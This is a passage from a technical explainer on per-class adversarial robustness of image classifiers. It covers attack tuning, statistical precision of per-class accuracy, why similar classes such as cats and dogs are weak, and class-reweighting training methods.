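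To see where PGD was likely to fail, Tian and colleagues measured how evenly each network spread its probabilities, using the variance of the ten probabilities for each image, averaged by class. The variance is 0.09 if one class has all the probability and zero if all ten classes have equal probability. On all four networks, the variance was lowest for deer and second lowest for cats, and it was much lower on the HE network than on the other three. The attack therefore failed most on the network and the classes with the most even probabilities.

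The failure had changed two rankings:

- HE was the most robust of the four defences under PGD. Under the best version of Temperature-PGD for each network, it is the least robust, behind TRADES (54.6%), MART (54.3%) and Madry's training (51.8%).
- Birds were the second-weakest class on the HE network under all five original attacks. Under Temperature-PGD deer are more than ten points weaker than birds.

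All five attacks gave similar estimates of robust accuracy on birds, and all five estimates were too high. An attack's upper bound on robust accuracy can be much looser for one class than for another, so a comparison between classes is fair only if the attack works about equally well on all of them.

When the difference between two attacks varies by class, it can also be a sign that one of them is badly tuned. On Madry's network, CW left 37.7% of cats correctly labelled, compared with 25.3% for PGD, but the two attacks were within a point of each other on horses. In the soft-label paper, CW lowered the average accuracy of a similarly trained network slightly more than PGD did, so it is not inherently weaker. The 12-point difference on cats is large, though the small sample of images may explain part of it.

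### Classes and perturbation types

All the rows so far are for L∞ changes. No published table appears to give a single network's accuracy on each class under L∞, L2 and L1 changes and under rotations, though existing results each cover part of the question.

Benz and colleagues come closest to a table of attacks by classes. They tested one ResNet-56 on adversarial examples and on natural corruptions such as fog, frost and blur. Cats were the weakest class under the adversarial attack, but dogs were weakest under most of the corruptions, by a clear margin for frost and pixelation. So the weakest class can depend on how the images are altered, at least for a network with little robustness. The network was probably trained normally, since its clean accuracy was 93.7%, and the attack must have been mild, since accuracy fell only to 59.5%.

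Other results compare separate networks. Xu and colleagues found that randomized smoothing, which defends against L2 changes, had high error rates on cats and dogs and low ones on automobiles and ships. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025), an L∞-trained wide ResNet had 61.0% average and 33.8% worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, while an L2-trained one of the same size had 83.6% and 64.5%. The comparison doesn't list the weakest classes, and the two networks used different amounts of synthetic training data.

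The per-class scores that Shah and colleagues calculated for 17 L2-trained networks also fit the L∞ results. Birds, cats, deer and dogs have the four lowest scores on every network. The bottom two are cats and dogs on 13 networks, and cats and deer on the other four. Birds are never in the bottom two, although they often were under Tian and colleagues' L∞ attacks. This difference may have nothing to do with the norm, because the scores come from unattacked images, and dogs were also second from the bottom in three of the four transfer rows, where the attack did very little.

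Tramèr and Boneh provide an indirect clue with their observation that most images resist either all of the tested perturbation types or none. Their published accuracies show how strong this tendency is. If a network's accuracy is a₁ under one type, a₂ under another and u under their union, the share of images that resist exactly one type is:

$$(a_1 - u) + (a_2 - u)$$

For the CIFAR-10 network trained with the max method on L∞ and L1, the share of images that resist only one attack type is (65.7 − 61.1) + (62.5 − 61.1), or 6.0%. Another 61.1% resist both types and 32.9% resist neither. For L∞ changes and rotations, the share that resists only one type is larger, at 13.4%.

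The following inference about individual classes seems to be untested. If the 6.0% is spread evenly over the ten classes, the L∞ and L1 rows can differ by at most six points in any column. Gaps between classes are often 40 points or more, so both rows would have nearly the same strong and weak classes, and a second L_p row would add little about which classes are weak.

But the images might not be spread evenly across classes. If the 4.6% that resist only L∞ changes were all cats, and the classes were equal in size, accuracy on cats would be 46 percentage points higher under L∞ attacks than under L1 attacks. The overall figures are consistent with this. For rotations, such differences could be even larger.

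The inference also doesn't extend to networks trained against only one attack type. On Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network, more than half of the images resist L∞ changes but not L1 changes. Accuracies in its L1 row would therefore be far lower than in its L∞ row, and the L∞ row would show little about which classes resist both.

### How to read the patterns

The table below lists common patterns, their likely causes and a way to check each one. It applies when the evaluator's table of attacks by classes includes a row for unaltered images and one for the union of the attacks.

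| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One class is weakest in every row | The network finds the class hard to tell from others | See whether it is also weakest on unaltered images |
| Two classes swap places between rows by a point or two | Chance, especially with few images per class | Test more images |
| A row is almost the same as the row for unaltered images | The attack hardly works | Run a stronger attack before drawing conclusions |
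| A stronger attack lowers all classes by a similar number of points | The weaker attack missed some images in every class | Add steps or restarts until accuracy stops falling |
| A stronger attack lowers one or two classes far more than the rest | The weaker attack was failing on those classes | Change the loss or rescale the class scores |
| A gradient-free attack beats PGD on one class | Gradient masking that affects mainly that class | Run both attacks on the same images, with more queries |
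| One class stays high while the others collapse | The network gives that label to most images it can't recognise | Count how often it predicts the label |
| All classes are close to zero | The budget is too large, or the network has no robustness | Try smaller budgets |
| A class is strong under one perturbation type and weak under another | The network relies on features that resist only one type | Look at the union row for that class |

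## How precise are per-class results?

A class's robust accuracy is measured on only a fraction of the test images, so it is less precise than the overall figure. On CIFAR-10, the margin of error for one class is about three times the margin for all ten combined.

### The margin of error for one class

Suppose a class has a true robust accuracy of p, and its n test images are a random sample. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is:

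$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

The measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For a class with 1,000 images and a measured accuracy of 25%, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 25% ± 2.7 points.

| Test set | Images per class | Standard error (points) | 95% interval at 25% accuracy |
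|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all images | 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images in all | About 100 | 4.3 | ±8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.3 | ±8.5 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 6.1 | ±12.0 |

The second row applies to many studies that test several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh used 1,000 test images, as did Maini and colleagues. Small samples are still common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images. About 1,000 images are enough to measure overall accuracy to within about three percentage points. But with 100 images per class, accuracy of 25% on cats and 33% on deer would not show that the classifier is weaker on cats.

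These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. A better attack could still lower the accuracy of any class.

The formula also breaks down near zero. If an attack succeeds on all 100 images of a class, the standard error comes out as zero, although the true accuracy might well be 2%. The Wilson score interval avoids this. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring how well a model does on subgroups of its data, uses it for accuracy:

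$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Here p̂ is the measured accuracy. The interval runs from 0% to 3.7% if 0 of 100 images withstand the attack, and from 1.6% to 9.8% if 4 do. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) reported accuracies of 0% with standard adversarial training and 4% with their own method for the weakest class of CIFAR-100. The two intervals overlap, so a difference of four images could be due to chance.

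### Why the lowest figure is usually too low

Both of those figures are also the lowest of 100, and the lowest of many results can be low partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 classes all have a true accuracy of 40%, and each has 50 test images. Some classes will happen to have unusually hard images, and others unusually easy ones. On average, the lowest measured accuracy would be 18.6% and the highest 62.7%, a gap of 44 points between equally robust classes.

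| Classes, all with 40% true accuracy | Images per class | Expected lowest (%) | Expected highest (%) | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 37.6 | 42.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 27.9 | 52.4 | 24.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 18.6 | 62.7 | 44.1 |

At the other end of the ranking, statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that the best of several measured results tends to overstate the winner's true performance, especially when it has many close competitors.

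Random variation is too small to matter much on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Xu and colleagues measured a gap of 48 points between automobiles and cats, ten times what chance would produce among equal classes. Random variation matters a great deal on ImageNet, where a class with a true accuracy of 5% has an 8% chance of scoring 0% on 50 images. A worst-class accuracy of zero therefore doesn't prove that any class has no robustness.

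Other measures of inequality have the same bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst group, and found that sampling noise inflates all six. For the variance, they worked out by how much:

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average of } \text{SE}_k^2$$

The correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it. With 50 images per class, that term can't exceed 50 when accuracies are in percentages. Tian and colleagues reported a variance of 637 in accuracy between ImageNet classes under attack, so if they used all 50 images per class, most of that variance reflects real differences between classes.

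Putting an interval around the variance is harder. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the test images, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the variance each time. But each new sample adds noise to what was already in the original. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 with equal true accuracy, 1,000 times. The 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even when each recalculation subtracted the usual correction for noise. When they subtracted nearly twice as much, to allow for both layers of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

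### Allowing for the choice of class

One remedy is to split each class's test images in half, find the weakest class on the first half, and measure its accuracy on the second. If a class looked weak only because its first half happened to contain hard images, its second half will probably contain fewer of them. In the example with 1,000 equal classes, the second measurement would average 40%, the true accuracy.

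*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that an ordinary confidence interval on the second half is valid no matter how informally the analyst used the first half. The drawbacks, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), are that the interval is wider and that the analyst may pick the wrong candidate from the first half. For a class at 25%, the interval widens from ±2.7 to ±3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from ±12 to ±17 on ImageNet.

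Picking the wrong class as the worst also biases the estimate of worst-class accuracy upward, because no class is less robust than the true worst one. The lowest per-class accuracy on the full test set is biased downward. On average, the true value lies between these two estimates.

Alternatively, an evaluator can keep all the images and calculate intervals that hold for every class at once. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% chance of error by the number of classes. With ten classes, each interval has a 0.5% chance of missing the true accuracy, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%. The interval for the weakest class is therefore valid, whichever class that turns out to be. On CIFAR-10 this method gives ±3.8 points at 25% accuracy, the same as splitting the data. On ImageNet it gives about ±25 points, much wider than splitting does.

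Bonferroni intervals include the same correction whether or not several classes are nearly tied for worst. Zrnic and Fithian propose a correction that concentrates on the nearly tied classes, and their interval approaches the ordinary, uncorrected one when the worst class is far behind the rest.

Averaging over a group of weak classes, such as the weakest 20% that Pethick and colleagues report, also reduces the bias. In the example with 1,000 equal classes, the weakest tenth would average about 28%, still below the true 40% but much closer to it than the single lowest figure. Choosing the weakest classes on one half of the data and measuring them on the other removes the remaining bias. On ImageNet, the second half would contain 2,500 images from the chosen 100 classes, enough for an interval of less than ±2 points.

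### The bound in GF-Score

Shah and colleagues also give a bound that holds for all classes at once. With ten classes and 1,000 samples of each, every class score is within 0.069 of its true value with 95% probability. This is much looser than the binomial interval of ±2.7 points, or 0.027, for three reasons:

| What the interval covers | Half-width |
|---|---|
| The accuracy of one class, chosen in advance, at 25% | 0.027 |
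| The accuracies of all ten classes at once, at 25% | 0.038 |
| The same, using Hoeffding's inequality | 0.055 |
| The same, for a score from 0 to 1.253 | 0.069 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any set of values within a fixed range, so it has to allow for the widest possible spread. The binomial formula uses the known spread of yes-or-no results, which is smaller at 25% than at 50%. The last step only changes the scale, because the GF-Score runs from 0 to 1.253 instead of 0 to 1.

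The bound on the gap between the strongest and weakest class is 0.137, twice the bound on a single class score. Three of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks had smaller measured gaps, including Wu2020, supposedly the fairest. By this bound alone, the classes in each of these networks might be equally robust, though the real uncertainty is probably smaller. With 1,000 classes and 50 samples per class, the same formula gives a bound of 0.41 on each class score, a third of the whole scale.

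### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Suppose 30 of 100 cat images withstand attack A and 22 withstand attack B. If the attacks had run on separate sets of images, the difference would be 8 points ± 12, which is inconclusive. But both ran on the same images, so the evaluator can compare the results image by image:

| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct under A** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
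| **Wrong under A** | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| **Total** | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Only 12 images have different results under the two attacks, and B is the attack that succeeds on ten of them. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these 12 results would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.9% of the time. B is therefore probably the stronger attack on cats.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes for comparing two classifiers. One of its examples has a split of 25 to 15, which is less conclusive because 40 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time.

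For an interval, let b and c be the numbers of images that withstand only A and only B:

$$\text{SE of the difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

In the example, this gives 8 ± 6.6 points, an interval about half as wide as the unpaired one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to testing language models, recommends paired comparisons where practical because they improve precision without requiring more test data.

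The benefit of pairing depends on how much the two sets of results have in common. When Wei and colleagues compared accuracy on clean and distorted images, pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital distortions. The reduction was less than 10% for photographs of screens and prints taken with extreme camera settings, where the classifiers got nearly every image wrong. Pairing should also help little when one of two attacks fools the classifier on almost every image.

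Readers can also get b and c from a published table by subtracting the union accuracy from each separate accuracy, as in the previous section. For Tramèr and Boneh's max network on CIFAR-10, 46 of the 1,000 images withstood only the L∞ attacks and 14 withstood only the L1 attacks. The difference in accuracy is 3.2 ± 1.5 points. An unpaired calculation would give a margin of ± 4.2 points, wide enough that the difference might seem due to chance. If a table gives the union accuracy for each class, readers can do the same calculation class by class.

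Two classes never share images, so a comparison between cats and deer can't pair results image by image. With 1,000 images in each class and accuracies near 25%, the margin of error on the difference between their accuracies is ±3.8 percentage points.

### Variation between epochs and training runs

So far, only the choice of test images has varied, while the network has stayed the same. Training also adds variation, which affects the result for the weakest class far more than the average.

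*CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on fairer adversarial training, tracked a CIFAR-10 network during training. Between epochs 101 and 120, worst-class accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while overall accuracy changed by less than one point. The network reached its best overall robust accuracy, 53.2%, at epoch 108, but its worst-class accuracy was only 23.5%. Two epochs later, the figures were 52.6% and 28.1%. Choosing the epoch with the best overall accuracy would have lowered worst-class accuracy by almost five points for an overall gain of 0.6.

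Pethick and colleagues found much the same with standard adversarial training. When they chose the training epoch by average robust accuracy, the network's robust accuracy was 51.4% on average and 23.5% on its worst class. Choosing by worst-class accuracy gave 49.1% and 28.6%. They made both choices on separate validation images. Choosing the epoch on the test images would inflate the reported worst-class accuracy, because the evaluator would be picking the highest of many results that vary partly by chance.

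The swings between epochs are too large to come from images changing independently. If each of 1,000 cat images independently had a 25% chance of withstanding the attack at every epoch, the class accuracy would change by more than 3.8 points between two epochs only about one time in 20. A swing of 10 points means that many images in a class become easier or harder to attack at the same time.

Ordinary training is much steadier. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times with different random seeds. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, and errors on different images were almost independent. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half, so nearly all of their advantage was luck. These results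 don't cover adversarial training, and Jordan found real differences between runs when training was unstable.

Results for the weakest class are less stable across repeated runs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The figures are means and standard deviations. Pethick and colleagues tested with 20-step PGD, while Wei, Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack.

| Training | Runs | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class accuracy (%) |
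|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Pethick and colleagues | 3 | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 2.5 |
| Pethick and colleagues' own method | 3 | 50.1 ± 0.1 | 30.8 ± 5.2 |
| PGD training, *CFA*, best epoch | 5 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 20.1 ± 1.3 |
| PGD training, *CFA*, last epoch | 5 | 43.0 ± 0.4 | 15.5 ± 1.8 |
| TRADES, *CFA*, best epoch | 5 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 21.7 ± 0.5 |

Standard deviations from three or five runs are rough estimates. But if the true value is 2.5 points, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 3.5 points about a third of the time. If each method is trained only once, a gain of that size on the weakest class can't be attributed to the method. Averaging over the two weakest CIFAR-10 classes doesn't reliably reduce this variation. In the three PGD-trained runs, that average had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, larger than that of the single worst class.

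The runs of each method also share the same test images, so the standard deviation across runs leaves out the error from sampling those images. For a class with 20% accuracy and 1,000 test images, this error adds a margin of about ±2.5 points, which more training runs would not reduce.

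## Why are the same classes weak?

Cats, deer, birds and dogs are weak mainly because CIFAR-10 contains other classes that look like them. Adversarial training widens the existing differences in accuracy between classes.

### Similar classes

A confusion matrix shows how often a classifier assigns each label to images of each true class. Tian and colleagues published these matrices for adversarially trained networks under attack on six datasets. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, most errors stayed within the animals or within the vehicles, and the network labelled almost no STL-10 dogs as trucks. The matrices were also roughly symmetric, so if a network often mistook one class for another, it often made the reverse mistake too. On SVHN, for example, it often confused the digits 6 and 8 with each other.

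For cats, exact counts are available. The network below had TRADES training, and the attack was Temperature-PGD.

| Label given to 1,000 cats | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

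Under attack, 87% of the wrong labels were other animals, compared with the 56% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The attack made errors two and a half times as common but barely changed this share, which was 86% beforehand.

Tian and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a similar class. On another network, the attack caused 200 cat images to be misclassified as dogs. After they removed all dogs from the training set and retrained the network, the attack failed on 119 of those 200 images. They had expected that the images would usually be misclassified as some other class instead, but for these 119, dog was apparently the only wrong class the attack could produce.

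The published counts lack a control, though. Retraining would correct some of the cat errors by chance, and nine classes are easier to tell apart than ten. A control could remove trucks instead of dogs and count how many of the 200 recover. The 119 cats are also only 12% of the class, while the gap between the strongest and weakest CIFAR-10 classes in these experiments was 53 points, so confusion with dogs is only part of the problem.

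In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained robust classifiers on only five classes, either cats with four other animals or cats with the four vehicles. The cat images were the same in both cases. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when grouped with animals and the highest when grouped with vehicles. So how hard cats are to classify robustly depends on the other classes.

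### A two-class model

Similarity doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training would widen the gap. Xu and colleagues studied this in a model with two equally common classes, where one is more spread out than the other:

$$x \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{hard class} \\ \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\, \sigma^2 I) & \text{easy class} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = (\eta, \dots, \eta), \quad K > 1$$

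The best linear classifier weights every feature equally, with or without an attacker. It compares the sum of the features with a boundary value, and only this value differs between ordinary and robust training. A single feature is therefore enough to show the effect.

Suppose the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts "hard" above the boundary and "easy" below it.

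1. Ordinary training puts the boundary where the two bell curves are equally high. At 0, halfway between the means, the hard class's curve has a height of 0.121 and the easy class's curve only 0.054. An input of 0 is more likely to be hard, so the boundary lies further left, at −0.34.
2. An attacker with a budget of 1 moves every input by 1 towards the other class. For the classifier, this is the same as having means of 1 and −1.
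3. At 0, the heights are now 0.176 for the hard class and 0.242 for the easy class. The easy class's curve is narrower and steeper, so its height there rises much more.
4. An input of 0 is now more likely to be easy. The best boundary moves right to 0.24, closer to the hard class.

With one feature, the boundary is:

$$t = K\sqrt{\frac{4m^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln K}{K^2-1}} \;-\; \frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,m$$

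Here m is η for ordinary training and η − ε for robust training. The boundary always moves towards the hard class as m shrinks. The table shows the resulting accuracies in per cent, all for an attack budget of 1.

| Training budget | Boundary | Hard class, clean | Easy class, clean | Hard class, attacked | Easy class, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 87.9 | 95.2 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
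| 0.5 | −0.08 | 85.1 | 97.2 | 70.6 | 82.1 | 76.3 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 81.1 | 98.7 | 64.8 | 89.2 | 77.0 |

Robust training raises average accuracy under attack by 2.3 points but lowers the hard class's accuracy by 10 points. Without it, the two classes would have been almost equally accurate under attack.

In the model, the easy class becomes more accurate on clean inputs, but all ten CIFAR-10 classes lost clean accuracy when Xu and colleagues measured real networks. To correct this, they added many weak features to the model, with means smaller than the attack budget. An attacker can reverse these features, so a robust classifier ignores them. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more.

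### Spread or distance?

In Xu and colleagues' model, a class's difficulty comes from its spread. Lee and colleagues kept the unequal spreads but varied the distance between the classes, and proved that both the hard class's error and the difference in error between the classes shrink as the classes move apart. An attack has the same effect as moving each class's mean closer to the other by ε, so it increases both. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of distance by training classifiers to tell birds from deer, birds from horses, and birds from trucks, in order of increasing distance. As distance increased, accuracy on birds rose and the gap in accuracy between the two classes shrank.

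With only two classes, however, distance can't make one weaker than the other, because it is the same for both. If the classes also have the same size and spread, the classifier must be equally accurate on each. With three classes, distance can make one weaker. Lee and colleagues give the example of three identical bell curves in a row, where the middle class is hardest because it has a neighbour on each side. Cats are in a similar position in CIFAR-10. In the table of cat errors under attack, dogs, frogs, deer and birds each account for more than 80 of the wrong labels. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) likewise found that cats are closer to dogs, birds and deer than to automobiles and trucks, and that similar classes are confused more often.

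Lee and colleagues found that, across the ten classes, robust accuracy rises with a class's average distance from the others and has no apparent relation to its spread. This suggests that spread isn't the main cause, but they measured the distances inside adversarially trained networks. If training pushes two classes together, their distance and their accuracy would both fall, so the correlation doesn't show which comes first. The five-class experiment is better evidence because it changed the neighbours directly.

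Distance to the decision boundary can also explain why a weak class may have normal accuracy before an attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) describes a toy classifier with about the same accuracy on three classes, although the points of one class lie much closer to a decision boundary than those of the other two. A small change would push many more of that class's points across the boundary.

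### Unequal class sizes and heavy tails

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, started from a different kind of inequality, in which two classes have the same spread but one is R times as common as the other. They analysed only clean accuracy.

In a simple example, two classes differ in one normally distributed feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of a for the rare class and −a for the common class. If the common class is R times as frequent, the best boundary is at ln R / (2a), which is closer to the rare class's mean. Robust training against perturbations of size ε replaces a with a − ε, which moves the boundary further towards the rare class. For R = 4 and a = 2, setting ε = 1 moves it from 0.35 to 0.69. The boundary moves because the feature now separates the classes less well, so the classifier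 relies more on how common each class is.

The effect can be extreme. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, there are four strong features and 48 weak ones, and one class is 7.4 times as common as the other. The ordinary classifier has an error rate below 0.1% on both classes. The robust classifier also has an error rate below 0.1% on the common class, but it gets half of the rare class wrong.

This mechanism can't explain the weak classes in CIFAR-10, where all classes have the same number of images. With R = 1, the robust classifier in Hu and colleagues' model is equally accurate on both classes. Xu and colleagues' model does produce an accuracy gap between classes of equal size, because it assumes the classes have unequal spreads.

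The two analyses also differ in how general the widening is. Xu and colleagues considered only normal distributions. Hu and colleagues also tried the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has far more extreme values, and got two other outcomes:

- If one class is common enough, the best classifier gives every input that label, with or without robust training. The gap is 100 points either way.
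- If the classes are far apart relative to R, robust training narrows the gap. For R = 4 and means of 10 and −10, a budget of 2 moves the boundary from 3.4 to 2.7, away from the rare class.

Robust training therefore doesn't have to widen the gap. Experiments gave mixed results as well. On MNIST, the gap added by adversarial training grew as the class sizes became more unequal, as the model based on normal distributions predicts. On CIFAR-10, the added gap almost vanished when one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because the network without adversarial training was already wrong nearly always on the rare class. Hu and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images are more scattered than MNIST digits and suspect this explains the difference. If so, such models are at best a rough guide for photographs.

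### Stronger training

In the two-class table, a larger training budget raises the average and lowers the hard class. The ResNet-50 that Ma and colleagues trained behaved the same way, losing accuracy on cats as its average rose. They also tested a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet, using FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack at two test budgets each. In all 18 combinations, every increase in the training budget raised both the average robust accuracy and the variance between classes. (One of the 18 sets of results seems to be a copying error, since three of its four accuracies are identical to those for another attack.)

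These results support a trade-off less strongly than they appear to, because some growth in the variance is inevitable when accuracy rises from near zero. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation between classes clearly grew only for the ResNet-50 under FGSM. Repeated training runs can also differ by as much as the 4.2-point fall on cats, and Ma and colleagues gave no error bars. But accuracy on cats fell at every step, from 12.0% to 10.9%, 8.9% and 7.8%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

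Ma and colleagues also proved that the variance grows with the training budget in a model with two normal distributions. A related theorem compares adversarial with ordinary training. Hu and colleagues reported that its proof is missing a step and uses an inequality that fails for small budgets. The experiments don't depend on that theorem.

### Backgrounds

Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat images on which their network stayed most confident under attack had plain white backgrounds. They gave all 1,000 cat test images a white background and attacked the same network again. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Under attack, cats labelled as dogs fell from 254 to 136, but cats labelled as airplanes rose from 34 to 76, perhaps because many airplanes appear against a pale sky.

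The network seems to use the background as a clue to the class, but only the cats received white backgrounds. If the network has learned to associate white backgrounds with cats, giving dogs white backgrounds might cause it to mislabel them as cats, and overall accuracy might not improve. White pixels are also already at their maximum value, so an attacker can only darken them, and this restriction may explain part of the gain.

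A second experiment tested more directly whether backgrounds can cause confusion between classes. Tian and colleagues put MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, giving some digits, such as 2 and 3, the same background and others, such as 2 and 5, different ones. They then trained a network on these images and attacked it. Under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background. This pattern was much weaker on unaltered images, and the backgrounds had almost no effect on the accuracy of ordinary training.

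The digits had kept their shapes, so the backgrounds must have determined which classes the network confused. But the attack budget was 0.5, larger than the usual 0.3 for MNIST. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is enough to turn any image into the same flat grey. The network can give this grey image only one label, so at most one class can have any true robust accuracy. The experiment therefore shows which wrong labels PGD tends to find, but it is only weak evidence of how much backgrounds weaken a class at normal budgets.

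### Data or training?

Cats had the lowest accuracy in all 20 combinations of defence and attack that Tian and colleagues tested, which suggests that the data determine which classes are weak. Shah and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their class scores and pointed to the visual similarity of cats and dogs. In their ImageNet results, one class had the lowest score in three of the five networks and another had the highest in all five. Such agreement would be extremely unlikely by chance among 1,000 classes.

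Agreement between robust networks doesn't rule out training as the cause, because all of these networks had some form of robust training. But cats and dogs were already the two weakest classes in Xu and colleagues' ordinary network, and adversarial training tripled the class gap on clean images. The data largely determine the order of the classes, and adversarial training widens the gaps between them. It widens them much less on ImageNet, where ordinary training already leaves very large gaps.

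"The data" here has to include the whole set of classes, since adding a similar class to the dataset can make an existing class weak.

The choice of training images also matters. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports that, for an adversarially trained wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images was not the one with the lowest on the test images. Some of the weakness must therefore come from differences between classes in how well robustness carries over to new images. The two-class models leave this out because they assume the best possible classifier for the true distributions. A remedy that gives extra weight to whichever class does worst during training may also favor a class other than the one that is weakest on new images.

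## Can training strengthen the weak classes?

On CIFAR-10, the better training methods raise robust accuracy on the weakest class from about 20% to about 30%, but they usually lower the average over all classes somewhat. On datasets with many classes, the gains are too small to measure reliably.

### Trading dogs for cats

In TRADES, a constant β, normally 6, sets the size of the penalty for inconsistent predictions. In the simplest experiment, Tian and colleagues lowered β to 0.5 for dogs and left it at 6 for the other nine classes. Under Temperature-PGD, accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, while accuracy on dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%.

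A smaller penalty puts less pressure on the network to keep the label "dog" for every small change to a dog image. The boundary between dogs and cats can then move towards the dogs, which leaves more room for the cats. Dogs lost slightly more than cats gained, so the average over ten classes would have fallen by 0.15 points if nothing else had changed.

The two-class model from the previous section shows why such an exchange can be cheap. Keep its numbers and its attack budget of 1, but suppose training counts each error on the hard class more than once:

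| Weight of a hard-class error | Boundary | Hard class, attacked (%) | Easy class, attacked (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 64.8 | 89.2 | 77.0 |
| 1.4 | −0.01 | 69.4 | 83.8 | 76.6 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

Raising the hard class's accuracy by 4.6 points lowers average accuracy by 0.4 points, and raising it another 5.4 points lowers the average by a further 1.8. In this model the average is highest at a weight of 1, so any change from that weight lowers it, slightly for small changes and more for larger ones. A real network isn't at the best possible setting for new images, so in principle a change could raise both the hard class's accuracy and the average.

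### Class weights and margins

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, applies this idea to every class. It splits a class's robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}_k = \text{clean error}_k + \text{boundary error}_k$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the network labels correctly before the attack but not after it. FRL starts from a network that is already robust and tries to keep both kinds of error, for every class, within 5 or 7 points of the average. After each round of training, it measures the errors on 300 held-out images per class and increases the weight of any class that exceeds the limit:

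$$\phi_k \leftarrow \phi_k + \alpha\,(e_k - \bar e - \tau)$$

Here φ is the extra weight, e the class's error, ē the average error, τ the permitted excess over the average and α the step size, initially 0.05. If the clean error is 35% on cats and 16% on average, and the permitted excess is 5 points, the error on cats is 14 points above the 21% limit. The update adds 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.007, to the extra weight on cats, and later updates keep adding weight until the error falls to the limit.

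Changing the weights alone did little to reduce the boundary error. When Xu and colleagues multiplied the weight of the deer's boundary error by up to 4.5, that error fell but the clean error on deer rose. FRL therefore also raises the perturbation limit used in training, called the margin, to as much as 16/255 for the weak classes. The results below, converted from error rates, are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, with a permitted excess of 5 points.

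| Training | Clean, average (%) | Clean, worst class (%) | PGD, average (%) | PGD, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| FRL, weights only | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| FRL, margins only | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
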